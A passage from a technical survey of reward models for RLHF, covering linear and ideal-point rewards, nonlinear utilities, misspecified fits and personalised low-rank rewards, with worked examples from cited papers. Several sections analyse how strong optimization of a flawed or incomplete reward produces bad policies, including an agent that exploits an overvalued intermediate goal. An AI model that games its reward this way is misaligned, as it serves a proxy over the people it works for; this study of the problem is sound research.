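Ohsaka and Togashi then simulated a feedback loop. Each model started with half of every user's data, recommended 50 new items to each user, learned which of them the user had liked, and trained again. Models with more dimensions collected more data, especially about less popular items. The 64-dimensional song model got its data from a small part of the catalogue. On films, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than the 64-dimensional one only in the first round, so a test that stopped there would favour the wrong model.

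They suggest that low-dimensional models recommend a narrow range of items because such models can express too few rankings. They prove that n items in d dimensions allow at most n^min(K, 2d) different ordered lists of the top K. With K = 50 and d = 64, this bound is n⁵⁰, which rules out nothing because n items can't form more than n⁵⁰ such lists in any case. The bound alone therefore can't explain the results.

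Another theorem in the paper seems more relevant. Suppose a group of users all rank certain popular items above certain niche items. For all of these users, the model then ranks any item whose vector is a weighted average of the popular items' vectors above the niche items, whether or not the users like it. The same is true of items whose vectors lie in a larger cone around the popular ones, and the cone grows as the lists of popular and niche items get longer.

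### Short lists

Often it matters only which few options rank highest. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) studies this problem for search engines that score documents by an inner product with a query vector. An older result shows that if the designer can choose the document vectors freely, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for some query to rank any given set of k documents at the top, however large the collection is.

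However, the scores may be almost equal. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) give every vector length one and require the chosen documents to score at least m and all others at most −m. For sets of 10 out of 1,000 documents, the older construction needs only 21 dimensions, but the margin m it guarantees is below 10⁻⁶⁶. With a margin that small, a linear reward would need an extremely long θ to produce a noticeable preference.

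With no limit on dimension, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.16 for k = 10. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log n is enough to get close to this margin. Ignoring the constant, which they don't calculate, that is about 70 dimensions for 10 out of 1,000 documents and about 210 for 10 out of a billion. A few thousand dimensions therefore seem like plenty for short lists, if the vectors are designed for the purpose. A frozen φ learned by predicting text might still lack the distinctions that people care about.

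### Ideal points

Under a linear reward, if a little more formality improves an answer, a lot more improves it further. The ideal-point model instead gives each person a favourite point u, and utility falls with the distance from it. According to *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one* (2010), Coombs introduced this model in psychometrics, where it also goes by the name of the unfolding model. If utility is minus the squared distance, an option with features z has utility

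−‖z − u‖² = 2u·z − ‖z‖² − ‖u‖².

An ideal-point model scores an option z by its negative squared distance from an ideal point u, which expands to −‖z − u‖² = 2u·z − ‖z‖² − ‖u‖². The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is the inner product of (2u, −1) and (z, ‖z‖²). An ideal-point model with d features is therefore a linear reward with d + 1 features, where the extra feature is the option's squared length and its weight is always −1.

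A person whose favourite point is (0.6, 0.6) has the preference vector (1.2, 1.2, −1). Answer M scores 1.44 − 0.72 = 0.72, the answer at (0, 0) scores 0, and the other two each score 2.4 − 4 = −1.6. M ranks first, which was impossible with the original two features.

The extra feature also allows more rankings. *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) restates Good and Tideman's 1977 count of the maximum. In a plane, ideal points allow up to 18 rankings of four options and 916 of ten, compared with 12 and 90 for linear rewards. For n options in d dimensions, the maximum grows like n^(2d), the same rate as for a linear reward with one more feature. Poorly placed options allow far fewer rankings. Ten options equally spaced along a line allow only 18, however many dimensions the space has.

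The ideal-point and linear models give the same rankings if all option embeddings have the same length, because the squared-length term then cancels too. They also agree when a person's favourite point u is extremely far away, because being nearer to u then means being further in the direction of u.

### Fitting everyone's rankings at once

So far the options' positions were fixed. If we can choose them too, an ideal-point model with at least min(n, m − 1) dimensions can fit any rankings of m options by n people, as Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007) proved in *Euclidean preferences*.

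One of their constructions uses a dimension for each person. Coordinate i of an option is minus its rank in person i's list, and person i's favourite point lies at distance c along axis i. The squared distance from person i to an option a is then

c² + 2c·(rank of a for person i) + ‖a‖².

For a large enough c, the middle term decides the order, so options that the person ranks higher are nearer.

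Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, show that the same number of dimensions is enough for the p-norms, a family of distance measures that includes Euclidean distance and the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For arbitrary norms, they prove this only for populations with two distinct rankings and conjecture that it holds in general.

These guarantees are of little use for reward modelling because, as with one-hot features, they don't extend to answers that nobody has ranked.

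With n people and m options, some sets of rankings can't be represented in fewer than min(n − 1, m − 1) dimensions. For example, no line can represent three people with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, whose majority choices form a Condorcet cycle. Each option comes last for somebody, but on a line the middle option is never the furthest from anyone, so it can't be anyone's last choice. Longer cycles of the same kind rule out spaces with more dimensions.

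Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, study an ideal-point model that fits a population as well as possible and is then applied to a new person, whose ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible ones. The error is the share of pairs that the model's closest available ranking puts in the wrong order. They prove that the expected error can be at least 7% when the number of dimensions is far smaller than both the number of people and the number of options, and the population has at least as many distinct rankings as the model can represent at once. The last condition seems unnecessary for a new person with a random ranking, because Good and Tideman's count limits the number of available rankings wherever the options are placed.

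The 7% is also a very loose lower bound. A plane allows about 1.2 × 10¹¹ rankings of 1,000 options, and the probability that a random ranking agrees with any given one of them on at least 65% of pairs is below 10⁻¹⁴. So for nearly all random rankings, even the closest available ranking gets more than 35% of pairs wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Real preferences are not random

People's rankings have a lot of structure. Someone who prefers a short answer to a medium one is unlikely to rank a very long answer first. If a model can express most of the rankings people actually have, it matters little that it excludes nearly all other possible rankings.

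Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023), in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, tested 7,741 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They proved that 91.5% of the sets don't exactly fit an ideal-point model in a plane. About 4% do, mostly because they contain very few voters or options. One unusual voter is enough to prevent an exact fit, so they also looked for an arrangement of the options that fits as many voters as possible.

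| Options | Rankings that a plane allows | Share of all rankings | Average share of voters fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 of 120 | 38% | 87% |
| 6 | 101 of 720 | 14% | 59% |
| 7 | 197 of 5,040 | 4% | 60% |
| 8 | 351 of 40,320 | 0.9% | 42% |

With eight options, an arrangement in the plane can express less than 1% of the possible rankings, yet these include the rankings of 42% of voters. The fit is this good partly because the researchers arranged the options after seeing the votes, and because small groups of voters are easy to fit. But their search was simple and may have missed better arrangements. The gap between 1% and 42% is large enough to suggest that two dimensions capture much of the structure in these votes, and reward models have thousands of dimensions.

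### Stance and wording

A reward model's embedding comes from text, so its many dimensions may mostly describe things people don't care about. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether text embeddings capture what people agree with or only how it is worded.

The study used 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. Each participant had written an opinion and rated other statements. The researchers predicted which of two statements a participant would rate higher from the similarity between each statement's embedding and the embedding of the participant's own text. The embeddings have length one, so this similarity is a linear reward with the embedding of the participant's text as θ. Four embedding models predicted between 58% and 65% of these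 comparisons correctly.

To separate stance from wording, GPT-4o rewrote participants' opinions in two ways. One version kept the stance but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the stance. A good predictor should give the first version the higher score. On 875 such pairs, the best of the four models, sentence-T5-XL, did so 48% of the time, and the other three did so 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. The models apparently succeeded on real statements largely because people who agree tend to use similar words.

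This could mean that the embeddings contain little information about stance, or that a participant's own text is a poor choice of θ. To find out, Blair and colleagues froze the sentence-T5-XL embedding and, for each dataset, used votes to learn a separate linear map from it to 20 dimensions. They applied the map to both the participant's text and the statements, and tested it on participants whose votes they hadn't used.

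| Method, all with the same frozen embedding | Real ratings | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's own text | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Inner product after a learned linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Ideal-point model after a learned linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Ideal-point model after a learned nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |

The learned maps were not trained on any rewritten pairs, so the frozen embedding must already contain a good deal of information about stance. The inner product in the second row is still a linear reward in the original features, with a better θ for each participant. About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough for the ideal-point version to beat a general-purpose embedding fine-tuned on synthetic rewritten pairs. That fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48% to 80% on the rewritten pairs, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real ratings.

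No participant rated the rewritten pairs, so the "correct" answer rests on the assumption that people prefer statements that share their stance, regardless of wording. This weakness matters less for abortion, where the assumption is reasonable, than for chatbot answers, where wording is part of what people judge.

The test still points to a risk for RLHF. As in the earlier example of answer length, a reward model can predict choices well by relying on wording that tends to accompany a stance rather than on the stance itself, and its accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not reveal this.

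The ideal-point model's extra squared-length term made no measurable difference on real ratings but helped by about eight points on the rewritten pairs. The nonlinear map did worse than the linear one on both, which Blair and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

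## When the true utility is not linear in the features

An ideal-point utility becomes linear once the developer adds the squared length of the feature vector as another feature. If a feature required to make a person's utility linear is missing, no θ can represent that utility, and the fitted reward stays wrong however many comparisons people make.

### One of two attributes

Suppose a student asks why a theorem is true and wants the answer to contain either a proof or a worked example, but not both. An answer with neither is unconvincing, and an answer with both is too long. Let φ₁ be 1 if the answer has a proof and 0 otherwise, and define φ₂ the same way for a worked example. The student's utility is 2 if the answer has exactly one of them and 0 otherwise.

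A linear reward gives 0 to "neither", θ₁ to a proof alone, θ₂ to an example alone and θ₁ + θ₂ to "both". A proof alone must beat "neither", so θ₁ has to be positive. An example alone must beat "both", so θ₁ has to be negative. No θ meets both conditions. Adding a constant doesn't help, because every linear reward satisfies

r(1, 0) + r(0, 1) = r(1, 1) + r(0, 0),

while the student's utilities add up to 4 on the left and 0 on the right.

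Adding the product φ₁φ₂ as a third feature removes the problem. This product equals 1 only for "both", and the weights (2, 2, −4) on φ₁, φ₂ and φ₁φ₂ reproduce the student's utility exactly.

Utility can fail to be linear in several ways:

- **Interactions:** the value of one feature depends on another, as it does for the student.
- **Thresholds:** a feature matters only once it passes some level, like the minimum accuracy of 0.7 in the earlier example.
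- **Satiation:** each further example in an answer helps less than the last.
- **Lexical priorities:** no gain in style makes up for any loss of safety. A very large weight on safety reproduces this if the features take only a few values. If both vary continuously, no numerical utility function does, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

### When utility is additive

Additive utility has the form u₁(x₁) + … + u_d(x_d), where each uᵢ can be any function of its own attribute. It therefore allows thresholds and satiation but not interactions between attributes.

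In 1960 Debreu proved that continuous preferences have this form if at least three attributes matter and people's preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The student's preferences violate the second condition, because a proof improves an answer that has no example but spoils an answer that already has one.

With two attributes, additive utility requires a stronger condition, which Luce and Tukey gave in 1964. If someone likes (a, y) at least as much as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as much as (c, y), they must like (a, z) at least as much as (c, x). Under additive utility this follows from adding the two inequalities, because the terms for b and y cancel. Luce and Tukey also assumed that a change in one attribute can always compensate for a change in the other, which rules out lexical priorities.

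A policy is a gamble over answers, so the treatment of gambles in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives applies here. Utility is additive only if preferences between gambles depend on each attribute's own probabilities and not on which attributes occur together. A coin toss between "proof alone" and "example alone" includes each attribute half the time, as does a toss between "both" and "neither". Additive utility implies indifference between the two, but the student's expected utility is 2 for one and 0 for the other.

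A linear reward on the raw attributes also requires each uᵢ to be a straight line. If any uᵢ is curved, φ needs extra features to represent the curve. With 20 attributes at ten levels each, this takes about 200 features, while representing arbitrary interactions among the attributes would take 10²⁰.

Some preferences may not come from attributes at all. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes additive rewards but gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

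### What the fit converges to

Suppose people choose the first answer of some pair with probability p, and the linear reward predicts q = σ(θ·z), where z is the feature difference. With unlimited data, the average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures the randomness in the choices and doesn't depend on θ, so the fit minimizes the sum of KL(p ‖ q) over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If some θ makes q equal p on every pair, every term is zero at that θ and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the weights determine how the fit trades errors on some pairs against errors on others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) derives this for the reward implicit in a DPO policy, and the same algebra applies to a linear reward model.

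In the student's case, suppose the dataset contains only pairs that differ in one attribute. An answer with one attribute beats an answer with neither 88% of the time, and an answer with both beats an answer with one 12% of the time. By symmetry, the fitted model gives both attributes the same weight.

| Pairs involving "neither" | Pairs involving "both" | Fitted weight | Reward of "neither" | Reward of exactly one | Reward of "both" |
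|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −1.42 | 0 | −1.42 | −2.83 |

The same student with the same tastes appears to like "both" best, to like everything equally, or to like "neither" best, depending on which pairs are compared. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions only makes the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. The error is also easy to miss, since the fitted reward in the first row predicts 80% of new choices correctly, while the true utility would predict 88%.

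In the second row, the student looks like someone who chooses at random, though asking the same questions again would reveal the difference.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, one feature and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the features are 1, −1 and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, fitting the difference in their rewards gives θ close to 1, which ranks the second answer last although it is the best. With β = 1, training on that fitted reward lowers the average true reward from 2 to about 1.85, even with unlimited data. They present this as a failure of DPO that two-stage RLHF avoids, but a linear reward on this one feature would fail in the same way.

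One can define a target that doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this for scores that rank language models. It weights every pair equally and picks the scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of the choices. The same rule would give both of the student's attributes a weight of zero, which is stable but useless. The rule also requires an estimate of the log-odds for every pair, which is realistic for a few dozen models but not for all the answers a model could write.

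### Why optimization enlarges the error

Suppose the starting model gives the student "neither" 45% of the time, each single attribute 25% of the time and "both" 5% of the time. Among random pairs of its answers that differ in one attribute, 90% involve "neither", so the fitted weights are 1.42. KL-penalized training on that reward then produces the following policies:

| Policy | Neither | Exactly one | Both |
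|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| β = 1 | 13% | 61% | 25% |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 36% | 62% |
| β = 0.2 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

Mild training helps the student, but strong training gives the student almost nothing of value. The reward was badly wrong only about a rare answer, and training made that answer common. Pessimism wouldn't prevent this, because both weights are estimated well from the data, so the penalty for uncertainty is small. Fresh comparisons wouldn't fix it either, because a reward fitted only to answers from the β = 0.5 policy would have weights of about −1.8 and would rank "neither" first.

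Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses the same effect for the reward αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable and s is a spurious score for something that raters reward but that doesn't affect acceptability. A smaller β makes training select more strongly for both q and s. Gans's example has three answers and α = 0.6.

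| Answer | Starting share | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the starting model's answers, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, so the reward looks good. But as β approaches zero, the policy gives only answer 3, and average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4. The drop occurs only under extreme optimization, because answer 3's reward is just 0.02 higher than the next best answer's. At β = 0.1, average acceptability rises to 0.82, and it falls below its starting level only when β is less than about 0.008. If answer 3 had a larger lead, average acceptability would fall below its starting level at a much higher β.

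In tasks with many steps, a small error in one weight can be enough to produce a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through an intermediate goal, with a true reward of −1, to reach a final goal with a large reward M. Reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long time in a state with zero reward. If the fitted reward for the intermediate goal is even M/20, an agent maximizing the fitted reward stays there forever. It then receives a fitted reward of M/20 per step, but a true reward of −1.

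### Omitted attributes

Utility can also lie outside the span of φ because φ leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, each with a lower bound. The person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The system maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

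If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the system could lower one further, free some resources and use them to increase an attribute in the proxy.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must make the person worse off. For any level of utility u, consider the feasible states that give the person at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at or above u. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The converse also holds. For example, if utility is s₁ + s₂ and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, the system can keep raising one attribute and lowering the other without reducing utility, so the sets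 are not compact and harm is not guaranteed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. The person's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. If utility starts above 14.1, the system lowers it. The true utility here is linear, and the harm comes entirely from the two features missing from the system's objective. The loss is limited because, in this example, attributes below zero use up resources instead of freeing them.

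RLHF is safer than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in two ways. Annotators judge whole answers, so an omitted attribute can still affect the fitted reward through features that correlate with it, though optimization may break the correlation. The KL penalty also stops training well short of the limit that the theorem describes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy at regular intervals can prevent the loss of utility, which supports collecting comparisons about new attributes as the policy changes.

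Better engineering may not prevent such omissions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which are almost always incomplete because it is impractical to foresee and write down every contingency. Some parties also leave terms open deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more.

### Tests on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their assumption of linear utility on four datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, people involved with a food charity chose which organization should receive a donation. In the third, people chose which group of characters to save in trolley problems from the Moral Machine website. In the fourth, they chose between chatbot answers. The researchers fitted a linear and a quadratic utility to each person's choices, where the quadratic one adds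 the square of every feature, then tested both on that person's held-out choices.

| Dataset | Features | Choices per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic | People for whom quadratic did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 | 56 of 77 |
| Food donations | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 | 3 of 19 |
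| Trolley problems | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 | 1 of 200 |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 | 1,079 of 2,387 |

Log loss is minus the average log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better. The quadratic model is clearly better only on the kidney dataset, the one dataset with hundreds of choices per person. On kidney questions that people had already seen, its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 89.9% for the linear model. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate that people's inconsistency limits accuracy on those questions to 93.1%.

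They conclude that the linear model is the better estimator on the other three. That is fair advice for someone with 50 choices per person, but it is weak evidence that those people's utilities are linear, because the data are too few to detect a curve or an interaction. On the trolley problems, even the linear model had a log loss above 0.693, which is the loss from always predicting 50%. A model with all 190 products of two features also did badly there, as one would expect with 69 choices per person.

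When Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the quadratic utilities as the truth, they found that using linear utilities to choose for the group lost only 0.9% to 4.0% of the achievable welfare. But the model in this test picked between given pairs of options, so it couldn't search for new options where the linear utilities were most wrong, as a policy does in RLHF.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, asked 26 people to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system, each described by six figures such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. After about 40 questions per person, the fitted linear utilities matched 75.8% of answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" answers. Most errors were on near-ties, and accuracy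 rose to 91.2% when the researchers did not count errors on pairs whose fitted utilities differed by at most 0.1.

Zilberstein and colleagues also asked language models to predict the answers of 13 participants who had explained their choices in words. The best language model got 79.2% right and the linear utilities got 82.3%, a difference of four answers out of 130. They take this as support for linear utility. The linear model did predict well compared with those language models, but fitting a nonlinear utility would have been a more direct test, and they didn't fit one.

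Audits of trained reward models instead measure which features the model rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label the answers in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features, then regressed a reward model's scores on those labels. With the other labelled features equal, the model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training on the dataset and 2.09 points higher afterwards. After training, it also added 0.81 points for eloquence.

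The reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Misspecification could cause this, but so could noisy labels, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about as often. Among pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, which suggests noise or ambiguity. Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a sample of answers in a different tone with the same meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewrite made a rejected answer sound more positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 12%. The regression is itself additive, so it would not capture a reward for harmlessness that applies only to helpful answers.

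### The price of richer features

Defenders of the linear form can answer most of these examples by adding features to φ, including features for omitted attributes that the developer can measure. How difficult this is depends on whether the developer knows which feature to add.

A developer who knows that proofs and examples interact needs one extra weight, but one who knows only that some interaction exists among 20 yes-or-no features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to consider, and about a million weights if any combination might matter. Zhu and colleagues' bound implies that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Zilberstein and colleagues study two people whose utilities are assumed only to increase with each attribute. They prove that any method that reliably finds the outcome with the highest total utility needs, in the worst case, a number of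 bits that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Their proof uses utilities that jump from 0 to 1, so smoother preferences may require far less information to learn.

Asking people which features mattered in a choice can narrow the search for relevant features. Peng and colleagues do this, treat the other features as irrelevant, and create new comparisons by swapping the irrelevant features' values. In tasks about picking mushrooms and booking flights, this method produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. However, it only helps choose among features the developer has already listed.

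Roboticists have studied how a robot can detect that its reward model is missing a feature. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues studied robots that learn from a person pushing the robot's arm onto a better path. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from a laptop, and the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop. An ordinary learner would attribute the push to whichever known feature changed. Their robot also estimates how well any θ could explain the push, and barely updates its reward if none explains it well. In later work, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. A careless push also fits no feature, so the robot can't always distinguish a missing feature from a mistake.

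A developer can also try several feature sets and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices. With a fixed dataset, the extra data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. But Yinglun Zhu (2023) proves in *Interactive Machine Learning* that when a system learns only from the results of its own choices, not knowing the right model class raises the total loss during learning by a polynomial factor instead of a logarithmic one.

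Held-out accuracy can also understate the importance of the feature that matters most. If only 1% of the student's comparisons involved "both", adding the product feature would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without that feature, "both" would still have the highest fitted reward, so a strongly optimized policy would give the student "both" almost every time.

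## Giving each person a separate preference vector

Even if φ contains every feature that matters, a single θ can fit badly because the people who made the choices want different things. One remedy is to give each person u their own vector θ_u, but with 4,096 features, estimating each vector separately would take thousands of comparisons per person, and most people will answer a few dozen at best. Most personalised reward models therefore assume that people's vectors have a lot in common.

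### A few rewards that everyone shares

The usual form is the low-rank reward

r_u(x, y) = w_u·ψ(x, y) = w_u1 ψ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK ψ_K(x, y).

The K basis rewards ψ₁, …, ψ_K are the same for everyone, and each gives an answer a score. Person u's weights w_u set how much each score counts.

If the basis rewards are linear in a frozen embedding φ, then ψ(x, y) = Vᵀφ(x, y), where V is a matrix with one column for each basis reward. Person u's preference vector is then θ_u = V w_u, so everyone's vector lies in the same K-dimensional subspace. For 1,000 people and 4,096 features, separate vectors would have about 4.1 million entries in total. With K = 8, V has 32,768 entries and each person adds 8 weights, for a total of 40,768, or about 1% as many.

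### Training the basis and adapting to a new person

Training requires a record of who made each choice. The developer looks for the basis and the weights that together maximize

Σ log σ(w_u·[ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)]), summed over all people and their comparisons.

As noted earlier, fitting features and weights together isn't a convex problem, so the result can depend on where training starts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce this dependence in three steps:

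1. They build a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, and enter 1 if the person chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. A singular value decomposition then approximates the table using K numbers per person and K numbers per pair.
2. They train a network to predict each pair's K numbers from its text.
3. They adjust the network and the people's weights together to maximize the likelihood, with a penalty on long weight vectors.

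The first step works only if many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in real datasets.

To adapt the model to a new person, the developer freezes ψ and fits only the K weights to that person's answers. This is a small logistic regression, but the estimates can be imprecise. Suppose K = 1, the person's weight is 1, and the two responses compared in each question differ by 1 on the basis reward. The standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.71 after ten answers and 0.32 after fifty. About one time in ten, the estimate after ten answers is zero or negative.

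Choosing the questions well reduces how many each person has to answer. Shenfeld and colleagues ask each person to compare the two responses whose reward gap is most uncertain for that person, as Das and colleagues did for a shared reward. To create this pair, Shenfeld and colleagues find the direction in the K-dimensional space about which the person's previous choices give the least information, then use a language model to generate two responses that differ along it. In their tests, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

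### What the basis rewards mean

Even when the data determine every person's reward, they do not determine the basis of features used to describe it. In the earlier example, one person's reward is 3 × accuracy + brevity and the other's is accuracy + brevity. Let s be accuracy plus brevity and t be accuracy minus brevity. The first person's reward is then 2s + t and the second's is s. All rewards and choice probabilities are unchanged, but the second person now seems to care about only one feature.

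In general, if R is any invertible K × K matrix, replacing V with VR and each w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves θ_u the same, because

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u.

Reading a basis reward as a criterion that people use is therefore risky. Shenfeld and colleagues' penalty on long weight vectors removes some of the ambiguity, but it still allows any rotation of the basis. They asked GPT-4 to name the directions along which answers' scores vary most. Its labels, such as "informal versus formal", resemble the traits they had built into their simulated users. Those directions are a reasonable convention, but real people's tastes may not line up with them.

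*LoRe* restricts the weights instead, requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. With a single basis reward, everyone's weight is then 1, so if that reward scores jokes higher, it does so even for people who dislike them. Adding a second basis reward in the opposite direction solves this. If the two directions are v and −v, with weights a and 1 − a, their weighted sum is (2a − 1)v, which can point either way.

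With weights of this kind, θ_u lies in the convex hull of the basis vectors. To express both likes and dislikes on q separate axes, the hull must surround the origin, which takes q + 1 basis vectors. The restriction therefore requires one extra basis reward, provided that training finds a suitable set. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated people with conflicting tastes. With one basis reward, *LoRe*'s method correctly predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, while a model with unrestricted weights predicted 89.0%. With two, *LoRe*'s method reached 88.8%.

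### More people or more answers per person

A developer with a fixed budget can recruit many people or ask a few people many questions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound that bears on this choice. Suppose m randomly chosen raters each make n choices, and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed reward model, the average loss on the data then differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

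(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. W is the variance of the loss within a typical person, and B is the variance of the average loss between people.

Asking each rater for more answers reduces only the term W/n. For example, let δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01. With 100 raters, the bound is 0.043 if each gives 100 answers and 0.042 if each gives infinitely many. Collecting one answer from each of 10,000 raters takes the same number of answers as the first case but lowers the bound to 0.006.

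Barreto and colleagues conclude that one answer per rater is ideal, though not always feasible. But the bound only describes how well the data measure a given model's loss. One answer reveals very little about a rater's weights, and one comparison per person isn't enough to determine how much people disagree. A developer who wants to learn a basis probably needs at least a handful of answers from each of many raters.

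Barreto and colleagues gave a two-billion-parameter language model K outputs instead of one and trained the whole network. They simulated raters who like or dislike each of 13 text features, such as length and the number of adverbs, and had them label about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Accuracy on raters with very mixed tastes stayed high once K was at least 32. Given ten choices from each of 500 new raters, the model with K = 32 predicted about 70% of their other choices.

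In another version, Barreto and colleagues first trained the network on pooled choices and then adapted only its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than one shared reward. They conclude that pooled training doesn't produce features that capture differences between raters. They may be right, but overfitting could also explain the result, because the last layer has far more than 32 weights to fit to ten answers.

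### Using a person's characteristics or uncertainty

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute the weights from what the developer knows about a person, such as age and education. If c_u is a list of these characteristics, the reward is

c_uᵀ Θ φ(x, y),

where Θ is a matrix of rank K. A new person doesn't have to answer any questions, but two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same reward.

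Lee, Sun and Liu combine this model with pessimism and bound the policy's shortfall. With d_c characteristics, d features, rank K and n comparisons, the bound scales as √((d_c + d)K/n). Without the rank restriction, it scales as √(d_c·d/n). With 20 characteristics, 4,096 features and K = 3, the unrestricted bound needs about 6.6 times as many comparisons to reach the same value. The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the true rank and starts from an estimate close to the true Θ. In simulations and on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, their policy had a smaller shortfall than Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy.

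A few answers may fit several weight vectors almost equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each person as a Gaussian distribution. A network converts each of the person's past choices into a Gaussian, and the product of these Gaussians describes the person. More certain choices have more influence on its mean, and its variance falls as choices accumulate. Each basis reward also has a Gaussian, and it gets more weight the closer that Gaussian is to the person's.

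The training loss also takes account of uncertainty. If μ is the weighted mean of the K basis reward gaps for a pair and s² is their weighted variance, the model predicts the choice with probability

σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8)).

When the basis rewards that matter to a person disagree about a pair, the prediction therefore moves towards 50%.

### Accuracy on simulated and real people

*LoRe* and Lee, Kweon and colleagues used the same three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's utility is a weighted average of ten existing reward models. TL;DR contains annotators' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the tests used data from 40 of those annotators. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries.

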